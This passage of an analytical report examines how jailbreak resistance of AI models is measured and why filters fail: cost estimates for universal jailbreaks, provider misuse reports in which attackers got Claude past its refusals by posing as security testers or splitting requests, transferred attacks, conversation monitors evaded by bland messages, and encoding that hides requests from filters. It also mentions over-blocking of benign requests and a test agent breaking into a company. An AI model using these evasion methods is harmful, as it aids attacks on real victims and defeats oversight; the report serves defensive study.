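When a search finds no universal jailbreaks, testers can't divide by the number of finds, but they can still estimate an upper limit on how common such jailbreaks are. Suppose a share *p* of the candidates the software could generate are universal jailbreaks. The chance that *n* random candidates all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 candidates work. If so, an attacker using the same software would need to try at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works.

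By the same rule, the average cost of a find is probably at least a third of the cost of a failed search. If a tester spent $5,000 and found nothing, that lower bound is about $1,670.

FAR.AI's $14,000 comes from a more elaborate calculation. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is then:

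price per query × queries per candidate × (candidates in the pool ÷ expected successes) × correction for near-duplicates

The correction raises the cost when the successful candidates are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. If no candidate succeeds, the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI follows the rule of three, sets the expected number of successes to 3, and gets a cost of $14,200.

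The announcement contrasts this figure with the $58 for Grok 4.5 and describes a gap of more than a hundredfold, but the two numbers come from different formulas. When the researchers applied the elaborate formula to all four models, Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. Both ranges exclude biology, which had no finds. On this comparison, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at least 24 to 139 times as expensive to break as the two weaker models.

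The choice of formula also changes which domain looks weakest. Under simple division, cybersecurity is the cheapest domain in which to break Grok 4.5, but under the elaborate formula it is the most expensive of the four domains where jailbreaks were found. This may be because many of the cybersecurity jailbreaks were similar. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

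The $14,200 bound may be too high for an attacker who screens candidates before testing them in full. Timm and colleagues also calculated costs for an attacker who skips the 8-request screening and tests every candidate in full. Skipping it makes Grok 4.5 about five to seven times as expensive to break, but the bound for the unbroken models stays at $14,200. This suggests that the bound is already based on a full test of every candidate.

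The $14,000 figure is also a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker would have about a one-in-four chance of finding one within the first 100. Those 100 tries would cost about $4,300, at the roughly $43 per candidate that FAR.AI's bound implies. The calculation covers only candidates made from FAR.AI's 67 building blocks. Six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200 at an assumed $200 an hour, which is one reason not to treat $14,000 as the price of breaking these systems by any method.

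### Hours without a find

Providers often cite long periods of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Some of this testing happens before launch, when a provider invites specialists to attack the system. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5* describes expert red-teamers trying to get past the model's biological safeguards. OpenAI supplied some of the test requests, and outside experts wrote others.

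Developers can also test a system through a bounty program, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an Anthropic program that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants tested an unreleased system, and researchers from an earlier program were the first to take part.

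The rule of three also applies to hours. If testers of similar skill spent 3,000 hours without a find, the rate would probably be lower than one find per 1,000 hours. But a leading specialist learns far more in an hour than a hobbyist does, and a hundred people who try the same ideas learn little more than one person would. A provider's report of thousands of hours of testing therefore means little unless it also describes the testers, their access and what counted as success.

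The absence of a known jailbreak is stronger evidence of security when a model has been tested more. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic stated that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Thousands of hours of testing before launch give this some weight, but the public had had little time to look for one. Anthropic released the model on June 9, suspended access on June 12, and restored it only on July 1, so the three weeks before the statement included only a few days of public use.

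An unclaimed $25,000 bounty suggests that nobody in the program had a universal jailbreak they were willing to hand over for that amount. Someone who expected to earn more by using or selling one would have kept quiet, and people outside the program couldn't claim the reward.

### Counting the attacks that still work

Testers can also keep a collection of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models and try all of them on each new one. They can do this quickly, without new research, on the day of release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks from 0DIN's collection worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5.

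The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. The drop from 91 to 11 may partly reflect a shorter test. 0DIN also runs a bounty program and sells a tool for scanning models, so it benefits when customers believe every model still has vulnerabilities. Its finding that Claude has improved is somewhat more credible because it goes against that interest.

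The counts are most useful for detecting old weaknesses that a provider has failed to fix. They are less useful for assessing new attacks, because providers patch jailbreaks that circulate widely. For this reason, Timm and colleagues rewrote public techniques instead of copying the exact prompts. A provider could reduce 0DIN's count to zero by blocking every entry in the collection and still be vulnerable to new jailbreaks.

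The number also doesn't measure how serious the jailbreaks are. Hall doesn't say how many harmful requests each one unlocked or how dangerous the answers were. Eleven narrow jailbreaks that produce rude jokes would matter less than a single universal one for biological weapons. The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks is probably why 0DIN found 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 when FAR.AI found no universal ones.

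The company Gray Swan instead measures how often individual attempts succeed. In November 2026 it held a public contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Participants varied widely around the average. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages. A provider that planned for the average participant would still underestimate the skilled ones, who do most of the damage.

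Gray Swan also runs its own tests on new models, and these show smaller differences between companies than FAR.AI's results do. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. Google may have strengthened its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two organizations' tests also measure different things. A model can have a low success rate per attempt and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

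### The cost of using a jailbreak someone else has found

FAR.AI's prices and the AI Security Institute's hours both measure the effort of finding a jailbreak. Using one that has already been found usually takes much less. If someone spent $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak and posted it online, and 1,000 people copied it, the search would have cost $14.20 per user. For a jailbreak that cost $58 to find, it would be about 6 cents. The people copying it would pay only for their own queries.

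The provider still benefits when finding a jailbreak takes substantial resources, because fewer people can search for one and the first public jailbreak is likely to appear later. The AI Security Institute argues that such delays give society valuable time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. But after a jailbreak becomes public, the protection depends mostly on how quickly the provider can block it.

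Some jailbreaks require skilled prompting and many retries even after they have been found, while others work on the first try for anyone who has the text. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks therefore has separate scores for how easily people can obtain a technique and how much work it takes to turn it into an attack. A provider can't distinguish the two kinds of jailbreak using a test that reports only how hard a jailbreak was to find.

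Searching for a jailbreak is also easier for the provider to notice than copying one. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in its test, and an attacker who sent even a small fraction of that number could lose many accounts. FAR.AI's prices cover only the queries, not the cost of replacing banned accounts. Someone with a working jailbreak needs to send only the requests they want answered, so the provider has far fewer chances to notice them.

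## Learning from misuse that has already happened

Testers decide what to try, so their results depend on guesses about what attackers want. Records of real misuse show what attackers asked for, what they got and how hard it was to get. Most of these records come from the providers. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Its investigators then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

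### Three hacking campaigns

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, to spy on about 30 organizations. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, among others. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

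The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

Outsiders had little evidence to check Anthropic's account against. Only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the activity. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026), the company published none of the technical traces that other defenders use to confirm an attack, and independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason.

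The evidence is better for a theft of Mexican government data that began in December 2025, because the attacker's conversations with Claude survived. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found them while looking for public traces of recent attacks. Check Point Research describes a single operator who had compromised nine government agencies by mid-February 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the operator stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. According to Gambit's later technical report, covered in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the stolen data also included 15.5 million vehicle records, and Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The hacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze data from 305 servers.

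Some details are in dispute. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. OpenAI said its tools refused the hacker's attempts to violate its policies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports on stolen data that Gambit attributes to the hacker's use of GPT-4.1, unless OpenAI was referring only to openly malicious requests. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its research.

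Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, that used AI at every stage. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The report gives no exact dates for the campaign, but Anthropic disrupted all the cases the report covers between December 2025 and August 2026.

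The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defense companies. The group took email from at least eight organizations, one of them a national prosecutor's office, and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

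When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents also changed and rebuilt it until the software no longer detected it. Attackers used to have to do this work by hand, so a new detection slowed them down. A separate Microsoft report from July 2026, on the method the group used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi, supports part of the case.

### Whether the attackers needed a jailbreak

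A jailbreak can be as simple as a false story. Many attackers needed nothing more elaborate, and some didn't need even that.

| Case | How the attacker got help | Refusals reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | A false claim to be testing security, and tasks that looked legitimate one at a time | None described |
| Mexican government theft | A false claim to be testing security, then a different approach when Claude objected | Some, throughout the campaign |
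| GTG-20006 espionage | Not described | None described |
| Iranian malware developer | Work split into small, harmless-looking requests | Nine of ten openly malicious requests |
| Missile developers in Yemen | Work split across sessions, with its purpose hidden | Many |
| Fraudulent dating apps | Instructions that looked like ordinary role-play | Almost none in the sample |

Posing as a security tester was already an established method. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who told Claude a similar story while stealing data for extortion. He may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, and some of his ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The story works because permission is the main difference between the crime and legitimate work like that of the penetration testers hired by a hospital.

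In the Mexican case, the hacker's claim to be working for a bug bounty wasn't enough to persuade Claude. When the hacker also told it to delete logs, Claude objected: "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." The hacker then changed approach and got through. Anthropic called this a jailbreak, and Live Science reports that it took 40 minutes. It can't have been very broad, because Claude went on refusing some requests. But the hacker only had to complete one project, and could rephrase or skip whatever Claude declined. The 40 minutes was little effort compared with the weeks of access to government networks that followed.

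The case of the Iranian malware developer shows that the form of a request matters. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were openly malicious, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller pieces. Anthropic doesn't say how far the refusal rate fell. Similarly, Claude refused to profile people for two Iranian surveillance units but fulfilled many of their requests to build surveillance software.

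A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps, on which over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. The apps advertised these personas as human. A safeguard could detect little in any single conversation, because the instructions given to Claude resembled those of a legitimate companion app and neither the deception nor the payment scheme was visible there.

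Anthropic's safeguards sometimes worked as designed but still allowed uses that worried the company. In about an hour, one user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. Anthropic became concerned because the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one, and because the user had reached Claude through a covert reseller. The user did not jailbreak the model, so a test for jailbreaks would not have revealed the problem.

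### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Learning what attackers usually do takes more than a few striking cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough recorded detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' methods, rather than sampling at random. This probably favors busy accounts over those whose owners gave up after a few refusals.

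Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to make malicious files harder to recognize. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

Those 54 accounts averaged 56.4 on the researchers' 0-to-100 risk score, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The score is the sum of the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. No other activity was as good a predictor of high risk.

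This result follows partly from how the score works. Someone who uses Claude inside a victim's network is already close to doing damage and is getting direct help with it, so two of the three components will tend to be high. The finding still helps a provider decide which activity to worry about, but it is not independent proof that these users caused more harm.

The result for technical skill is more informative, because the researchers removed skill from the risk score before comparing the two. The correlation was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the differences in risk (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of methods an account used was an equally weak predictor of risk. GTG-1002, a Chinese group, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 methods, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group was unusual because it had built software that let Claude carry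 out successive stages of an attack with little supervision.

Later cases also suggest that attackers working alone or with little experience can target dozens of organizations, so a provider can't assume that a user who seems like an amateur is harmless. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political and media organizations and broke into at least 14 of them, according to Anthropic. A group that targeted about fifty organizations included two Chinese undergraduates.

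The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. With this many accounts, such a large change is unlikely to be due to chance. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more users with low or moderate skill asking for help during live attacks. Changes in which accounts had enough detail to qualify could also have affected the share. The study also counts each account as one actor, although some people hold many. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh, described in the September report, rotated through 29 accounts.

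### What other companies have reported

OpenAI's published cases involve more fraud and propaganda. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams and several covert influence campaigns, including one that its Chinese operators called "cyber special operations". In August, the company banned accounts connected with a scam center in Poipet, Cambodia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the criminals there used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

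Each company chooses which cases to publish, so these differences don't show that hackers prefer Claude and scammers prefer ChatGPT. Attackers also use several models for one job, as the Mexican hacker did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an influence operator from China who did the same. In such cases, each provider sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless.

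AI was sometimes a minor part of the attackers' operations. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research center that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to help with the deception, but much of the center's published work was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

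An operation can also produce a lot of output without succeeding. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted little visible attention from real readers.

Copying a model is different because the attacker wants a large volume of output. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one attempt to copy its model. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, more than nine times the total it reported in February for three other companies. In 2026, Google also published a tracker of copying campaigns.

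### Why Fable and Mythos hardly appear

In all but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report, the attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception, which involved Claude Fable or Mythos, was a case of illicit copying, apparently by the Chinese company Zhipu.

Zhipu's experience is the best evidence that strong safeguards explain the absence. It tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered those less well protected. A researcher working on bird flu also used weaker models, spending weeks planning experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's classifiers robustly block such work on its stronger models.

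But safeguards probably don't explain most of Fable's absence from the report. Fable's extra protections concentrate on subjects such as hacking and biology, and would do little to stop someone from writing fake news or chatting under a false name. None of the report's ten cases of influence campaigns or dating fraud involved Fable either.

Many attackers may not have needed a more capable model. A Kenyan operator who ordered political posts in batches of 50 could get them from almost any model, and smaller models usually cost less. Even the serious hacking campaigns succeeded with Opus or weaker models. An attacker who already has a working setup has little reason to move to a model with stricter filters.

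Fable was also new, and Anthropic had it on public sale for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days the report covers, or a quarter of the time. If attackers with a free choice would have picked Fable one time in five, only about 5% of cases would have involved it (¼ × ⅕). The report has around 35 cases apart from copying, and the chance that none of them would involve Fable is 0.95³⁵, or about one in six, so its absence is weak evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic may also not have finished investigating cases from the last few weeks.

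Restricted access is a convincing explanation for Mythos, which only trusted partners could use. Criminals do want such models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. Restricted access explains much less about Fable, which was on general sale. Anthropic blocks some countries, but users there regularly reached Opus through resellers and fake accounts, and could have tried the same with Fable.

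Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier triggers no alert at the time, and AWS, not Anthropic, now holds the logs of customers who use Fable through Amazon Bedrock. But Anthropic requires Fable traffic to be stored for at least 30 days, whereas some users of older models hid their work by using arrangements that stored nothing. Misuse of Fable should therefore be easier to find than misuse of Opus, at least where Anthropic can search the logs.

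Restricted access is probably enough to explain the missing Mythos cases. Fable's safeguards clearly deterred one well-funded company, but the other missing cases could be due to the model's short time on sale and to older models being good enough for attackers. A report covering a full year of Fable's availability would be a much better test. It would also have to consider where the deterred attackers went, since Zhipu continued its work on less protected models.

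### What providers' reports leave out

Anthropic picked the most notable cases for its September report, so the number of cases of each crime is poor evidence of how common that crime is. The selection may also serve the company's interests. Cases of Chinese companies copying Claude support its complaints about those competitors, and the lack of cases involving Fable, its newest product, reflects well on that product. These interests don't make the cases false, but they are a reason to want outside confirmation.

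Anthropic's reports of misuse have become somewhat easier to confirm since the GTG-1002 disclosure. For many of its 2026 cases, Anthropic published technical traces, such as the attackers' web domains and server addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own records. Those defenders still can't see the conversations, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what Claude did and refused to do.

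Providers also learn of some cases only because others tell them. A tip from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. The attackers that providers catch may be the careless ones. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, but then named their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude.

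Providers often can't see what happens after a ban. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it. When a case like this is described as "disrupted", the customer has lost access to Claude, but the harm may continue.

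The largest gap is the lack of rates, since Guru and colleagues don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned in total or how many users it had. Without those numbers, a rise in bans is hard to interpret. If a provider bans 1,000 accounts one year and 2,000 the next, misuse may have doubled, but so may the number of users or the share of offenders it catches.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and reported finding roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. This count is more useful than a selection of the worst cases, and closer to a survey, because it includes the harmless ones, but it covers only activity that Anthropic had already linked to those institutions.

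Providers could estimate how much misuse they miss by using cases that outsiders discover independently. If outsiders found ten offenders and the provider had already caught six of them, its detection rate would be roughly 60%. The estimate would be imprecise with so few cases, and too high if careless offenders were easy for both the provider and outsiders to find. Customers and regulators would still learn more from it than from another list of banned accounts.

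## Identifying what better filters cannot fix

Some of the attackers in the providers' reports succeeded because a safeguard was badly made, while others would have got past any filter that checks one exchange at a time. A provider needs to know which problem it has before it spends money on a solution, because retraining a classifier can repair a bad filter but won't stop a criminal whose request is identical to an honest engineer's.

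### Attacks that transfer between models

If an attack built on one company's model also works on another's, the two models probably share a weakness. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used software to build attacks on small open-weight models, then tried the same attacks on commercial models with 388 harmful requests.

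| Model | Harmful requests answered when asked directly | Harmful requests answered under the transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |
| An early Claude model | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a success if any of several attacks worked. PaLM 2 also had a harder test than the others, because the researchers checked eight of its answers to each request and counted a success if any were harmful.

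All five models are long out of date, but the differences between them are still informative. The same attacks worked on nearly half the requests to the early Claude model and almost none of those to Claude 2, so attack success rates can vary widely between models that share a weakness. Some of the differences may have little to do with safeguards, however. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models did badly because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models used to build the attacks, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

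These attacks seem to transfer less well today. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says that transfer from open-weight models has weakened as companies' training methods have grown apart. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University describes jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open-weight models to leading commercial ones. CyberScoop's summary doesn't include dates for these transfers, and Fredrikson may have been talking about the 2023 paper he co-wrote, so the episode is weak evidence that such transfer is still common.

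The clearest recent case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes tests of the model through DeepSeek's own API. It refused every harmful request the researchers made directly. But a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded every time on V4-Pro without any changes. The researchers estimated that this attack took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which needed about 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

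This result is weak evidence about transfer between companies, since V4-Pro probably has much in common with its predecessor. It does show that DeepSeek released a new model without blocking a public attack on the old one. The company already had a warning from early 2025, when researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek can still add filters to its own API, but it can't update the copies of V4-Pro that people have downloaded.

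Because jailbreaks can transfer between models, an attacker can search for them on a downloaded model, where the provider can't see the attempts. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 attempts to find 20 promising jailbreaks, and one of the 20 also works on a commercial model. Searching on the commercial model would mean sending it 10,000 suspicious prompts, and the attacker could lose many accounts. After searching on a downloaded model, the attacker sends only 20. But an attacker can't download the private classifiers that surround a system such as Fable 5, so a jailbreak that works perfectly on the downloaded model may still fail against them.

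One discovery can also affect several companies. Zou and colleagues shared their early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. A provider therefore has good reason to test its system against jailbreaks reported for competitors' models as well as for its own older ones.

### What a single exchange doesn't show

An attacker can spread a harmful project over many messages, as the Iranian malware developer did, so that each one looks harmless. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a monitor meant to counter this by keeping a running score for the whole conversation. It raised no alert during 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

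Their monitor scores each message. The score is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack and negative if it looks more like ordinary use. The monitor then updates a total, which can't fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score of the latest message)

The monitor stops the conversation when the total score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 5 and every message in an attack scores +1.5, the total reaches 6 at the fourth message and the conversation stops. If the attacker splits the same project into blander messages that each score −0.5, the total stays at zero, its minimum, however long the conversation lasts. Statisticians have proved that this rule detects a change about as fast as any rule can for a given rate of false alarms. Their proof assumes that attack messages score above zero on average, which is no longer true when the attacker splits up the project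 this way.

Another defense in the study flags statistically unusual text. It detected nothing in 3,000 trials, because the jailbreaks were written in fluent, ordinary language.

The study covered six published defenses on open-weight models that people can run on their own machines, so the 87.9% doesn't describe the monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic. Pratap and colleagues also chose the scoring rule, because the monitor's original design didn't specify one. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message might detect a pattern that separate scores miss. But it would still miss the pattern if a user started a new conversation for each piece of the project, which is a reason to monitor accounts as well as conversations.

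Filters also can't distinguish between two people who send the same words. Suppose 1,000 users send an identical request for help with a piece of low-level software, and 990 are honest while 10 are building malware. A filter that uses only the text must either block the 990 honest users or help the 10 criminals. Better training can't help, because the text contains no difference to detect, so the provider needs information about the users to tell them apart.

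This problem is much worse in some subjects than in others. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a wide safety margin can work in biology but not in cybersecurity. Writing a rootkit, malware that hides deep inside a computer, is similar to writing an operating system driver, and AI companies earn much of their revenue from programmers. Even in biology, a wide margin can catch harmless questions. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a sensitive biology question and passed it to a weaker model.

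Over-blocking can deny defenders help when they most need it. According to Gleave, closed models refused to help OpenAI investigate how one of its test agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, so OpenAI had to use an open-weight model instead.

An exchange also doesn't show what the attacker is doing elsewhere. An attacker can take the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project to a well-defended model, and the openly criminal parts to an open-weight model with no filter. The well-defended model then never receives a harmful request, so its filter correctly allows every request. The hacker who stole Mexican government data also split the work between two companies' models.

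*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the least secure of the capable models within reach. One company can't solve that by improving its own filter.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Providers prefer small filters because a filter runs on every request, adding cost and delay. Cryptographers have formally argued that if a filter does much less computation than the model, the model can interpret some requests that the filter can't.

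Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, based their proof on time-lock puzzles. These are a cryptographic device from 1996 that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver has to find

r^(2^t) mod n

This means starting with the number *r*, squaring it *t* times, and taking the remainder after division by *n*, which is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so adding more computers doesn't speed this up. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

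For example, if *p* = 7 and *q* = 11, then *n* = 77. With *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, finds a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a *t* of 100 million, the solver needs 100 million squarings, while the maker's shortcut is still quick.

Now suppose a filter can run a million steps per request and the model can run a billion. The model can then read a request locked in a puzzle that takes 100 million steps to solve, but the filter can't. Ball and colleagues also proved that the attacker can make the locked request look innocent, so the filter can't stop it by blocking anything that looks strange. They showed that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish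 from the innocent ones.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out safeguards inside the model.

The proof also shows only that a vulnerable model exists, not that Claude or GPT is one. The model in the proof is built to look for a hidden puzzle in each prompt, solve it and obey the message inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior may seem contrived, but reply that an outside filter has to work on every model, whatever its internals. That is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters to control models it can't inspect. It is weaker for a provider that trained the model and can test it for this behavior.

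A related theorem covers filters on the model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but only when the harm is hidden too well for the filter to detect in the time available. Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Readable instructions for making a nerve agent are far easier to judge, so the theorem matters less for the weapons requests that providers worry about most.

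The revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) adds small experiments that test two publicly available filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that a reader had to decode them, Llama Guard let through 66% to 88%, depending on the disguise, and ShieldGemma let through 78% to 92%.

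Disguising the prompts clearly helped against Llama Guard but made little difference against ShieldGemma, which had already missed most of the plain prompts. Both filters were small, and neither result describes a commercial system with several layers. But disguised requests have also worked on commercial systems. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an October 2025 attack that got forbidden answers from Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The attack used a simple disguise and no real cryptography, so a somewhat stronger filter could probably have decoded the requests.

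A provider could close the gap by making the filter as powerful as the model, but users would pay more and wait longer. Xu and colleagues found that many defenses already need several runs of the model, or calls to extra models, to check one request. Ball and colleagues point out that such a powerful filter would also need its own safeguards.

The revised paper goes further and concludes that a company must invest at least as many resources in safety as in capability. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it compares the computation that a filter and a model can do on a request, not a company's budgets for safety and for building models. It also doesn't estimate how many hours or dollars it would take to break a real system.

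### Limits that apply to strong filters too

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already argued that even powerful filters have limits. It gave three reasons, which differ in practical importance.

One limit comes from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It implies that no general method can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a forbidden way, so no filter can be right about every program that a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, but they note that malware detection is very hard on real machines too. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is always right. A provider can still block every program that its filter can't confirm as safe, but this would block a lot of harmless code too.

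Another reason is that a model can encode its answer when instructed to. If the user can decode the answer but the filter can't, text that looks harmless may have a harmful meaning. In principle, almost any text could encode something forbidden, so a filter that sees only the answer would have to allow everything or block everything. This strict result no longer holds if the filter also reads the request, which may reveal what the user told the model to do.

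Glukhov and colleagues consider an extreme case of this argument, in which the filter allows the model only two answers. A user could in theory still extract a forbidden text, but only one binary digit per request. At eight digits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, so any provider that watched its accounts would have thousands of chances to notice the attack.

The third reason matters most in practice. Someone can combine permitted answers into something forbidden. Each function in a piece of ransomware may have ordinary uses, so a filter can judge every function correctly and still fail to prevent the ransomware. But the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so the method helps experts more than beginners. It therefore threatens Anthropic's defenses against skilled hackers more than its standard for chemical and biological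 weapons, which assumes a non-expert.

Glukhov and colleagues recommended that providers treat misuse as a security problem, using access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it.

### Neglect or inherent weakness

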